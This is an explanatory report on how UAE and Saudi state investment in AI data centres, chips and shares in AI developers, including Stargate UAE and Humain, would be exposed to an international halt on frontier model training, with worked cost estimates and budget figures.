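# Gulf sovereign AI investment and its exposure to a global training halt

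## What the Gulf states are buying and what a training halt is

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are Gulf monarchies that grew rich on oil and gas. Both governments now invest state money in artificial intelligence (AI) to develop a source of income beyond oil. Abigael (2026) reported in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* that Peng Xiao, who runs the Abu Dhabi company G42, sees a chance for the UAE to export intelligence instead of energy.

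The Gulf states are buying data centres, AI chips for them, and shares in companies, mostly American, that build AI models. An international agreement to stop training the most capable models would lower the value of some of these purchases and have little effect on others. The effect would depend partly on the agreement's wording and partly on what else the data centres and chips can be used for.

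### The main bodies

Six organisations do most of the buying. Four belong to Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds most of the UAE's oil wealth, and two are Saudi.

- G42 builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops AI models. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler and the UAE's national security adviser, founded it in 2018, according to Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, and he still chairs it. The Abu Dhabi Media Office lists Microsoft as a minority shareholder, and SWFI's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX* (2024) adds Mubadala and the US investment firm Silver Lake.
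- Core42 is the G42 company for cloud and AI infrastructure. It also rents capacity abroad, including 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, as Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reports.
- Mubadala is a sovereign fund, meaning an investment fund that a state owns. The government of Abu Dhabi holds all of its shares, according to Mubadala's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the UAE, chairs it, and The National (2026) put its assets at $385 billion at the end of 2025.
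- MGX, which dates from 2024, invests in AI companies and infrastructure around the world. Mubadala and G42 are its partners and Sheikh Tahnoon is its chairman. It has raised $49 billion for its first fund from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026).
- The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs its board, as PIF (2026) notes in announcing its strategy to 2030.
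- Humain is the Saudi national AI company, which the Crown Prince launched in May 2025. PIF owns 51% of it and the national oil company, Aramco, has owned the other 49% since a deal that closed in November 2026. Aramco is paying in about $2.6 billion in cash this year, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*.

The same few people run several of these bodies. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42, which builds data centres, and MGX, which buys shares. Going by the names in reports from the Abu Dhabi Media Office and Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), at least four other members of G42's board also attended MGX's board meeting in October 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the head of government chairs the fund that controls Humain. Anyone negotiating a halt with either state would be dealing with the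 owner of the assets at stake. Other investors would share some of the losses, though, because MGX's fund holds outside money and G42 has American shareholders.

Other Gulf investors have smaller positions. Qatar's sovereign fund launched an AI infrastructure company, Qai, in December 2025. The fund was also an early investor in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alongside the Oman Investment Authority and Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*).

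The UAE and Saudi Arabia are the main cases because most of the region's computing is there. At the end of 2024, Gulf operators had built or were building about 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 megawatts) of data-centre capacity, according to an industry count cited by Alexander. Capacity here means the electric power a data centre can draw. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each had about 40% of the total, Qatar had 10%, and Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain had little. Most of this capacity served ordinary cloud computing, so the count is a better guide to who builds data centres than to who depends on AI. Later plans are specifically for AI and are far larger. Abu Dhabi intends to build a 5 GW campus, which includes the Stargate UAE project, and Humain aims for 3 GW by 2030.

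### Training, inference and compute

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model, and inference is the computation that runs a finished model for its users. When someone asks a chatbot what to cook with lentils and spinach, the second or two of computing that produces the recipe is inference. The training took place months earlier, when a company used thousands of chips to process an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. NVIDIA's *What’s the Difference Between Deep Learning Training and Inference?* explains that inference depends on training, since without it there is no model to run. But a company that stopped training tomorrow could go on answering users' questions for years with the model it has.

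A data centre can often do either training or inference. Most AI data centres run on graphics processors (GPUs), which operators use for both, according to All About Circuits, an electronics trade publication. Some operators plan for this flexibility. *Agile AI architectures*, by Ranganathan and Vahdat, describes Google's approach as "fungible", meaning that one use of the data centre can replace another.

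However, an owner who pays for the best links between chips may not earn that money back from inference. Training a large model ties thousands of chips together so that they work as one machine, while inference breaks up into many small jobs. Chip makers have also begun to specialise, and the more specialised a building's chips are, the less its owner can count on switching tenants. Google's next generation of AI chips comes in one version for training and another for inference, according to DriveNets, a networking company. DriveNets sells equipment to data centres and so has an interest in the subject, but the trend is clear enough.

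Compute is computing capacity for AI, measured in chips, in the electric power the chips can draw, or in arithmetic operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation on two numbers. It also treats the total FLOP used in training as a key determinant of what a large model can do, which is why most proposals for limits start from that number.

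### What a training halt is

A training halt is a binding or agreed stop, temporary or lasting, to training AI models above a set level. The level is usually a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation or a number of linked chips above which a rule applies. Negotiators would set it to cover new frontier models, the most capable of their time, but not small models.

Most of today's AI business could continue under such a rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above its threshold and keep existing AI applications available. Because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one, a data-centre owner could still earn income from them, but inspectors would want access to the building to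 establish which they were doing.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models below a cap on training compute would keep improving through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research for this reason. This matters considerably to investors, because a rule that covers research as well as large training runs blocks more of an AI company's future products.

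Halts can differ in length, from a fixed term that governments may renew to a ban that lasts for decades. They can also differ in scope. Among the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, the highest ceiling on training compute is a thousand times the lowest. Their legal force can range from a treaty with inspections and sanctions to a promise that governments keep mainly to protect their reputations.

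No global training halt has taken effect, so any figure for what one would cost the Gulf is an estimate. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, was still working out the conditions under which two rival powers could sustain a pause.

The two Gulf states might also have little say in the terms. In Finke's scenario, NATO members and China sign first and then press other countries to join. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would not be among the first signatories.

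### Stranded assets and forgone gains

Estimates of losses from a halt can be badly wrong if they mix stranded assets with forgone gains. A stranded asset has already been paid for but loses value because a rule or a market change removes its expected use. A forgone gain is income that a project not yet paid for would have earned without the halt.

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a half-built data centre has spent $1 billion on land, buildings and power, and plans to spend another $4 billion, mostly on chips. The owner expects the centre to be worth $6 billion once it is finished and let to a company that trains models, a gain of $1 billion over the total cost.

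Then a halt takes effect and the training tenant withdraws. If the owner stops work and sells the site for $0.3 billion, it loses $0.7 billion of the money already spent, which is the stranded part. The owner also loses the expected $1 billion gain, which is the forgone part. The unspent $4 billion is neither stranded nor forgone, because the owner can still invest it elsewhere.

The owner may do better by finishing the centre for inference. If it would then be worth $4.5 billion, spending $4 billion to complete it would leave $0.5 billion, more than the $0.3 billion from a sale.

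| Billions of dollars | Value of centre or site | Still to spend | Left for the owner | Stranded | Forgone gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt, finish for inference | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Halt, stop and sell | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The owner ends up $1.5 billion or $1.7 billion worse off, so describing the halt as the loss of a "$5 billion project" would overstate the damage roughly threefold. Finishing the centre is better than selling it as long as the finished centre would be worth more than $4.3 billion to inference tenants.

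If the owner has ordered $2 billion of chips and cannot cancel the order, that money is effectively spent, even though no chips have arrived. If part of a project has been neither built nor ordered, a halt would deprive the owners of potential gains but would not strand any investment in that part. The announced size of a project is therefore a poor guide to how much a halt could strand. According to Hancock, only the first 200 megawatts of the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi were due to start up in 2026.

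### How a halt would reach the Gulf

Neither country leads in frontier models. G42 has developed language models and Humain has an Arabic one, ALLaM, but the two countries' larger investments are in supplying computing capacity and capital to other companies. A halt would hurt the two states mainly through its effects on their tenants and on the companies they part-own. It would affect rent from data centres, the value of chips already bought, and the value of shares in AI companies.

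After a training halt, rental income would depend on how tenants use the space. A tenant that mostly serves users would need about as much capacity as before, while one that had reserved a cluster to train its next model would want to leave. Its contract would determine whether it could leave without paying. Under a take-or-pay contract, the tenant pays for reserved capacity even if it goes unused, so the tenant bears the loss for as long as it stays solvent and the contract runs.

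A training halt could lower the value of chips through the market as well as through the rule itself. If training clusters around the world sat idle, their owners would offer them for inference, and the hourly price of renting a chip would fall for everyone, including Gulf owners who had never used their chips for training. Growth in the use of existing models would push prices up. The net effect depends on how much of the world's compute a halt would release and how fast inference could absorb it.

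MGX holds shares in OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. Humain put $3 billion into xAI and received SpaceX shares after xAI merged with SpaceX. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, about three times its previous valuation, Hancock reports. Some of that valuation reflects income from models that customers already use, much of which would continue during a halt, but the rest reflects models that do not exist yet. A halt that bound only American companies would therefore reduce the value of these holdings even if neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had signed an agreement.

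Owning three kinds of asset spreads the Gulf owners' risk less than the variety suggests. According to Al Bayan, MGX's board credited SpaceX's fast revenue growth to leasing compute, so a share in SpaceX is partly a claim on the same kind of rent that G42 and Humain hope to collect at home. Share prices could fall as soon as investors thought a halt likely, well before any government had signed one, whereas rent would fall only as contracts ended or tenants failed, which could take years.

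## Why AI is meant to replace oil income, and how much depends on it

Saudi Arabia still gets about half of its state revenue from oil. In the first nine months of 2026, oil brought in 446 billion riyals (SR), or about $119 billion at the kingdom's fixed rate of SR3.75 to the dollar. That was 52% of the SR859 billion total, according to finance ministry figures in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia posts $22.38bn budget deficit in Q3* (2026). Oil and oil products make up an even larger share of exports, at 69%, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026).

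Saudi Arabia's non-oil revenue, mostly taxes on goods and services, now covers about 37% of state spending, up from 16% in earlier years, the finance minister said in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia has no need to tap reserves* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it exceeded oil revenue for the first time since 2020, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026) reports. But the comparison looks better than it otherwise would because oil revenue had fallen by 23%.

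The same caution applies to output. Saudi Arabia's non-oil economy reached a record 57.7% of gross domestic product (GDP), according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). But *沙特2027年预算出炉* (刘, 2026), citing the official budget statement, reports that oil activity shrank by 14.6% over the first three quarters while non-oil activity grew by 1.8%. At those rates, an economy that was 54% non-oil would become 58% non-oil, almost entirely because oil had shrunk.

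A better measure of dependence is how large the budget deficit would be without oil revenue. The IMF projects that in 2026 Saudi government spending, excluding interest, will exceed non-oil revenue by 22% of non-oil GDP. Many Saudi builders, retailers and banks rely on that spending for their income, so they depend on oil even though they count as non-oil in the statistics.

The UAE starts from a stronger position. Oil and gas produce roughly a quarter of its GDP. The World Bank estimates that in 2025 the country ran a budget surplus of 4.7% of GDP, down from 6.4% the year before, and a surplus of 13.8% of GDP with the rest of the world. However, these national figures understate how much Abu Dhabi, which has most of the oil, depends on it.

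### What the Iran war did to the budgets

The war with Iran began in February 2026 and has repeatedly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Gulf's oil tankers. Saudi Arabia had an alternative route, a pipeline across the country to the Red Sea, but its oil production still fell by about 14%, to 7.9 million barrels a day, in the period to the end of August. The average oil price rose by 24% to $87 a barrel over the same period. Both figures come from *السعودية تواصل الإنفاق القياسي منذ مطلع 2026 رغم التوترات* (2026), an analysis in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية.

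Higher prices more than made up for the lost barrels for Aramco, but not for the state budget. Aramco's net income rose by 34% to $101.5 billion over nine months, while the state's oil revenue fell by 1.3%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026).

Higher spending caused most of the damage to the public finances. In December 2025 the Saudi Ministry of Finance (2025) budgeted for revenue of SR1,147 billion and spending of SR1,313 billion in 2026. By November it had raised its revenue forecast by SR44 billion, to SR1,191 billion, and its spending forecast by SR123 billion, to SR1,436 billion. This increased the expected deficit from 3.3% of GDP to 4.9%. The kingdom is borrowing to strengthen its defences and build trade routes that avoid Hormuz (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead*).

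Even 4.9% may be optimistic, because the deficit had already reached SR244 billion after nine months and the ministry expects SR245 billion for the whole year. The last quarter would have to balance almost exactly, which would require revenue of about SR332 billion, 28% more than in the third quarter. If revenue only matched the third quarter's, the full-year deficit would be close to SR320 billion, or 6% of GDP.

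The government plans a smaller deficit of 3.6% of GDP for 2027, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia approves SR1.39tn budget for 2027 as growth set to rebound* (2026). Military spending would take SR263 billion, nearly a fifth of total spending. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that cuts to utility subsidies would offset a 31% rise in financing costs. Martin notes that debt could pass the government's ceiling of 40% of GDP before 2030 if growth does not pick up.

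Saudi Arabia is not in crisis. The finance minister says the state does not need to draw on its reserves, and more than half of its debt carries interest below 3%. But between July and October the IMF changed its 2026 forecast for the Saudi economy from growth of 1.7% to a contraction of 3.3%, because it assumed a longer closure of Hormuz. The Saudi government estimates a contraction of 2.1%.

An IMF team that visited the UAE in July expected growth to slow only slightly, with uncertainty holding back tourism, transport, trade and property, Nukta reports. That forecast is probably out of date, since by الاقتصادية's reading of the October forecasts, the war has hurt Saudi Arabia's economy less than any other in the region except Oman's. The war also hurt tourism, trade and property, which the UAE built up to depend less on oil.

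### How gas becomes computing income

The case for AI as a replacement for oil starts with electricity, which the Gulf can generate cheaply from its own gas and sunlight but cannot easily sell to distant customers. A data centre uses that power on the spot and sells the result. Software written by a model in Abu Dhabi reaches a customer in Mumbai by undersea cable in a fraction of a second. It doesn't need a tanker to pass through Hormuz, although the war has damaged data centres as well.

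Both states also have land and capital. They can assign a large desert site to one project and connect it to power quickly, and their funds can pay for chips years before the rent comes in. Hancock quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who sees the Gulf's "appetite for scale and speed" as something rare it can offer Washington.

Data centres would, however, compete with other uses for this power. At full capacity, the planned Abu Dhabi campus could use as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Gas burned to power a data centre also cannot be exported. Solar power reduces the need for gas by day, but chips are too expensive to leave idle at night, so the operator needs batteries or gas as well.

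This worked example illustrates what the conversion is worth by comparing three ways of selling the gas needed to run a 1 GW campus for a year. The numbers are round assumptions and do not come from any Gulf contract.

- The campus draws 1 GW all year, or 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh).
- A gas plant turns 55% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so it burns about 54 million MMBtu. One MMBtu is a million British thermal units, the usual unit for pricing gas.
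- Gas sells for $10 per MMBtu at the export terminal, and electricity for $70 per MWh.
- Each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers, links and cooling, so the campus holds 500,000 chips.
- Customers rent the chips for 70% of the hours in the year, at $3 per chip per hour.

| What the owner sells | Quantity in a year | Price | Income (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas as fuel | 54 million MMBtu | $10 | 0.54 |
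| Electricity | 8.76 million MWh | $70 | 0.61 |
| Rented compute | 3.07 billion chip-hours | $3 | 9.2 |

Compute brings in about 17 times as much income as the gas would have earned as fuel. This makes the strategy attractive, but the comparison leaves out costs.

Suppose each chip costs $60,000 with its servers and networking, and lasts five years. The chips would cost $30 billion, or $6 billion a year. Buildings that cost $10 billion and last 20 years would add $0.5 billion a year, electricity at the price above $0.6 billion, and staff, repairs and other running costs $0.5 billion. The total is $7.6 billion a year. That leaves $1.6 billion a year on an investment of $40 billion, a return of 4% before interest on loans.

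The owner's profit depends far more on the rental price than on the cost of energy. Free gas would save the owner about 18 cents per rented chip-hour, while a drop in the hourly rent from $3 to $2.48 would wipe out the profit and a rise to $4 would nearly triple it. Calling this an export of energy is therefore somewhat misleading. Customers pay mostly for the use of a chip that the Gulf owner has imported, so the business is closer to leasing aircraft than to selling gas. The Gulf mainly contributes money and a site with power, and its main risk is a fall in chip rents.

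Oil is a different business because a barrel usually sells for far more than it costs to produce. Saudi state oil revenue in 2026 has been running at about $160 billion a year. At $1.6 billion of profit per gigawatt, the kingdom would need about 100 GW of data centres to replace it, even if the state took all the profit. Humain plans a little over 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). At a rental price of $4, the kingdom would still need about 34 GW. Compute could become a useful second income for Saudi Arabia, but it could not replace oil on any current plan.

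### What the national targets measure

Official ambitions sound much larger than this. According to Hancock, Saudi Arabia aims for AI to contribute 12% of GDP by the end of the decade, and the UAE 40% by 2031. She names no government document for either figure and does not define the contribution, though the definition matters a great deal. A narrow one would count only AI businesses, such as data centres that rent out chips. A broad one would add whatever AI helps everyone else produce, including the oil Aramco finds with better software and the hours a bank saves on paperwork.

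The targets are too large to fit the narrow definition. Saudi Arabia expects a GDP of about SR5,364 billion ($1,430 billion) in 2026, and 12% of that is $172 billion. The higher of the two capacity targets Humain has given for 2030 is 3 GW, which would bring in about $28 billion a year at the rent assumed above, or 2% of GDP.

The gap is just as wide in the UAE. IMF figures for population and income per head imply a GDP of about $567 billion in 2024, so the 40% target is worth $227 billion. A full 5 GW campus would bring in $46 billion, or 8% of GDP, so the country would need about five of them to reach 40% from rent alone. Both economies will have grown by the target dates, which widens the gap further.

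Most of the targeted contribution would therefore have to come from the use of AI across the economy. This limits both governments' exposure to a training halt, since most businesses could keep using existing models. A halt would put far less than 40% of the UAE's future GDP at risk.

GDP also overstates the gain from the compute business itself, because it includes rent before the owner sets aside anything to replace worn-out chips. In the example, the 1 GW campus would add more than $8 billion a year to GDP, but $6 billion of that would go on the next generation of imported chips. A country could therefore get close to a GDP target while becoming only slightly richer.

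### The size of the funds, and PIF's restraint

PIF has about $900 billion in assets, according to Hancock, more than twice as much as Mubadala. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's oldest large fund, does not publish its total, but most observers believe it is larger than Mubadala. The table compares the published figures with the two states' budgets and economies to give a scale for later estimates of loss.

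| Measure | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Saudi GDP, 2026 | 1,430 |
| PIF's assets | 900 |
| UAE GDP, 2024 | 567 |
| Mubadala's assets, end of 2025 | 385 |
| Saudi state spending, expected for 2026 | 383 |
| UAE government revenue, 2024 | 158 |
| Saudi government reserves at the central bank, projected for 2027 | 106 |
| Saudi budget deficit, expected for 2026 | 65 |

A loss of $10 billion would be about 1% of PIF's assets but 15% of this year's Saudi deficit. Which comparison is relevant depends on the kind of loss. A sovereign fund can absorb a large fall in the value of its shares without any effect on public services, because it does not have to sell them. But if the government has to replace lost rent or rescue a state company, it needs cash, so the loss should be compared with the budget and the reserves.

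Cash is already tighter in Riyadh. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, quoted by Hancock, says PIF "has been explicit that portfolio companies must reduce their draw on the sovereign". Davis is an outside adviser and was not speaking for PIF, but other evidence supports his account. In July the IMF advised the kingdom to make PIF's investments more selective and give private investors a larger role.

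Humain also seems to expect less money from its owner. It has begun preparing to sell shares to the public through listings in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and Hancock reports that it is seeking investors for a $2.5 billion data-centre fund. On the costs assumed above, $2.5 billion would pay for only about 60 megawatts of fully equipped capacity, so Humain will need to borrow heavily or find tenants who bring their own chips. Davis also sees a timing problem, because a 2029 listing would come before most of the construction spending.

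Some of the new money comes from the state. Aramco's investment in Humain, the kingdom's AI company, reduces the burden on PIF, but Aramco gets that money from selling oil. For now Humain depends on the income it is supposed to replace, and a fall in the oil price would leave both its owners, Aramco and PIF, with less to invest.

G42 is also looking for outside capital, though a shortage of state money explains this less well for Abu Dhabi. Soliman, quoted by Hancock, links the search to G42's wish to keep its access to American chips.

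### Does AI diversify these economies?

An economy becomes more diversified when its sources of income stop rising and falling together. Compute could help because its rental price depends on demand for using and training AI models, which is not closely tied to the price of oil. Rent from American AI companies would have made the Saudi budget a little steadier in the third quarter of 2026, when oil revenue fell by almost a quarter.

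But the new income would have its own concentrated risks. The rent would come from one industry and, in practice, from a few large tenants. It would be earned in the same places as the oil income, within range of the same missiles. The UAE's experience with tourism and property suggests that a new sector in the same location gives limited protection from a regional war.

Another weakness is that a large data centre takes thousands of workers to build but only a few hundred to run. This matters more in Saudi Arabia, which has 35 million people and 7% unemployment among its citizens, than in the UAE, where foreigners do most of the work. Humain plans a venture capital fund that could exceed $10 billion. The fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom, so a company could qualify without hiring any Saudis.

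Supporters of the strategy reply that the jobs and income will come from using AI, and that data centres are only the foundation. The figures support them. Saudi Arabia's non-oil economy is worth about $825 billion a year. If AI raised its output by just 1%, the gain would be $8.3 billion a year, about as much as a 1 GW campus would add to GDP, without the need to import half a million chips. The gain would also be spread over many industries, so it would not disappear if one tenant left.

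This reply is a good argument for adopting AI, but a weaker one for building campuses on the scale now planned, because a hospital in Riyadh can use a model that runs in Frankfurt. Some customers do need computing at home, such as ministries with secret data and companies that worry about losing access to foreign services in a crisis. Their needs would justify some domestic data centres, but not 5 GW in a country of 11 million people. Most of that capacity makes sense only if foreign customers rent it.

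## The data centres: planned, financed and running

By early December 2026 the UAE and Saudi Arabia had built little of the data-centre capacity they had announced, and foreign customers can rent only what exists. The assets a training halt could strand therefore depend on the stage each project has reached.

- Announced: a government or company has published a size and usually a date. The project may have no lender, builder or tenant, and dropping it costs little beyond design fees and some embarrassment.
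- Financed: an owner or lender has committed money to a particular site or purchase. The borrower can often still cancel whatever it has not drawn.
- Under construction: contractors are at work, and the owner has begun to order equipment that takes months to arrive, such as transformers, cooling plant and chips.
- Running: the chips are on and customers are using them.

State-backed builders sometimes start work before a bank has lent anything, so the second and third stages can come in either order.

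The sum at risk jumps when the owner orders chips. At the costs assumed in the earlier 1 GW example, a 200 MW data centre needs about $2 billion of buildings and $6 billion of chips. A halt that took effect just before the chip order would put at most $2 billion at risk, but a halt a few weeks later could put $8 billion at risk, even though the site would look the same.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and its partners

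The region's largest project is the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled on 15 May 2025. G42 will build the campus and run it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments reserved its computing for American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest clouds) and other approved cloud providers.

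That reservation would limit G42's choices after a halt. If a tenant left, G42 could not offer the space to a Chinese developer or simply to the highest bidder. It would have to find a replacement among approved cloud companies, some of which might have idle training clusters of their own.

Stargate UAE is the first part of the campus, a 1 GW cluster that G42 and its partners launched a week after the unveiling. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. G42 builds the Abu Dhabi cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco supplies the network and its security. SoftBank is also a partner, but mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the official launch statement, does not specify its role.

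The partners' financial contributions are much less clear. OpenAI and G42 did not disclose a cost at the launch, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names an investor for only one investment, which the UAE will make in Stargate's American sites. So the UAE is paying for capacity in both countries, while the American partners' known contributions to the Abu Dhabi site are expertise and equipment, and they expect to be paid for the equipment.

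G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the best outside estimate of the project's ownership. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and company statements. If the estimate is right, the Emirati side owns the most expensive part of the project, and OpenAI would share the loss from a halt only as far as its contract required it to keep paying.

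The buildings belong to Khazna Data Centres, which has 73% of the UAE's data-centre market. G42 owns most of Khazna, and MGX and Silver Lake own the rest, according to Finance Middle East. G42 bought a 40% stake from the telecoms company e& for $2.2 billion, which valued Khazna at $5.5 billion. Hancock reports that G42's executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake in G42 itself. After such a sale, part of any loss from a training halt would fall on the United States.

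Official descriptions of the site emphasise inference. The launch statement promises "low latency inferencing", meaning a short delay between a request and its answer. The Department of Commerce says that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the site. Being close to users shortens the wait for a chatbot's reply but hardly matters for a training run that lasts three months. Neither document rules out training, and OpenAI says the wider Stargate programme will build capacity on the scale that frontier models need. But if OpenAI mostly uses the Abu Dhabi site to serve users, it would still need most of the site during a training halt.

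### What the $30 billion pays for

News reports disagree about whether $30 billion is the price of the 1 GW cluster or of the entire 5 GW campus. A Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), gives it as the price of the cluster. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) gives it as the price of the whole campus.

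The confusion probably dates from January 2026, when the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that the campus was larger than Monaco and would cost more than $30 billion. The Monaco comparison fits the whole site, but Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, reported the sum as the cost of Stargate UAE and gave its capacity as 5 GW. The earlier estimate, from spring 2025, was about $20 billion.

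The founding documents use the name Stargate UAE for the 1 GW cluster, which will sit within a 5 GW campus. They give no price for either, so working out which one the sum covers requires estimating what each would cost.

If the $30 billion covered all 5 GW, it would come to $6 billion per gigawatt, which is less than the $10 billion assumed earlier for the buildings alone and would leave nothing for chips. If it covered only 1 GW, it would be close to Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion for the finished cluster, so Reuters' version is almost certainly correct. The full campus would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, and nobody has said where the other $150 billion or so would come from.

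### The first 200 megawatts

The first part of Stargate UAE was probably not yet running in late November 2026. On 23 November Epoch AI listed the site's power as zero and projected that two buildings of 100 MW each would open in December. Its newest satellite image was a year old, so it could have missed an unannounced start. But G42 and OpenAI would have good reason to announce an opening, and on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the 200 MW as expected later in the year.

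In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, promised the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE for the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). By June 2026 the target had moved to the end of the year (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). A delay of one quarter during a war is a good result for a large construction project.

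These two buildings are the part of the campus where a halt could strand the most money soonest. Epoch AI estimates that they cost $7.6 billion, including chips. Reuters expected the first phase to open with about 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). That number is consistent with 200 MW if each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Because the opening is so close, G42 has presumably ordered most of the chips and received many of them.

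The status and timing of the cluster's other 800 MW are less clear. Reuters treats construction of the whole gigawatt as having started in 2025, but Epoch AI saw no clear sign of a third building in its image of November 2025. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reports that in October 2025 G42 expected to finish the full cluster in three years, which means late 2028. That date looks safer than Epoch AI's central estimate of January 2028, which assumes that contractors started eight more buildings within a few months of the November image.

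Even with no halt in prospect, an owner might prefer to wait, because newer chips do more work for the money. Epoch AI measures computing in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It projects that the first 200 MW would provide 253,000 H100 equivalents for $7.6 billion, or about $30,000 each, while the later 800 MW would provide nearly 1.8 million for about $30 billion, or $17,000 each. By 2028, chips that G42 bought in 2026 will have lost much of their value to newer models. An estimate of what a halt would destroy has to exclude that loss.

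The remaining 4 GW of the campus has no confirmed tenants. In October 2025 G42's Talal Al Kaissi said the company was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers, Maccioni reported for Reuters. Maccioni also reported that the UAE and the United States had not yet completed the deal for the campus. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) named Google, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD among the companies in advanced talks. A year later Zanon still called the campus "planned".

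Khazna also has smaller, less publicised sites with firmer financing. It borrowed $2.62 billion for projects that include two data centres in Abu Dhabi with a combined 60 MW and one in Ajman, a smaller emirate, with 100 MW. They are due for completion between August and December 2026, according to MEED's *Khazna secures $2.62bn for UAE data centre projects*. The loan runs for up to ten years, about twice the chip lifespan assumed earlier. Khazna would have to keep repaying it through a halt of several years, whatever happened to its tenants.

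### Humain's plans and customers

All the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures that Hancock cites. Humain alone plans 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. In November it gave a higher figure for 2030, 3 GW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

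Between 2021 and early 2026, Saudi Arabia as a whole added roughly 90 MW of data-centre capacity a year. Humain, founded in 2025 and starting from almost nothing, would have to add about 400 MW a year to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, and about 630 MW a year to reach 3 GW. Builders in other countries have managed such a pace, so the plan is physically possible, but it requires one new company to build four to seven times as fast as that national rate.

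Such plans can shrink before construction begins, as happened at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea that is part of Neom, the kingdom's $500 billion development in the north-west. In February 2025 Neom and the developer DataVolt agreed on a $5 billion data-centre project there, with 1.5 GW due to run by 2028. In September 2026 Humain and DataVolt said construction had begun on 100 MW, which they expect to open in 2028 as part of a 360 MW phase. The 1.5 GW is now the eventual size of the campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The capacity due in 2028 has therefore fallen by more than nine-tenths without a halt. If a halt did occur, an analyst comparing the original plan with the result could easily blame it for this earlier shortfall.

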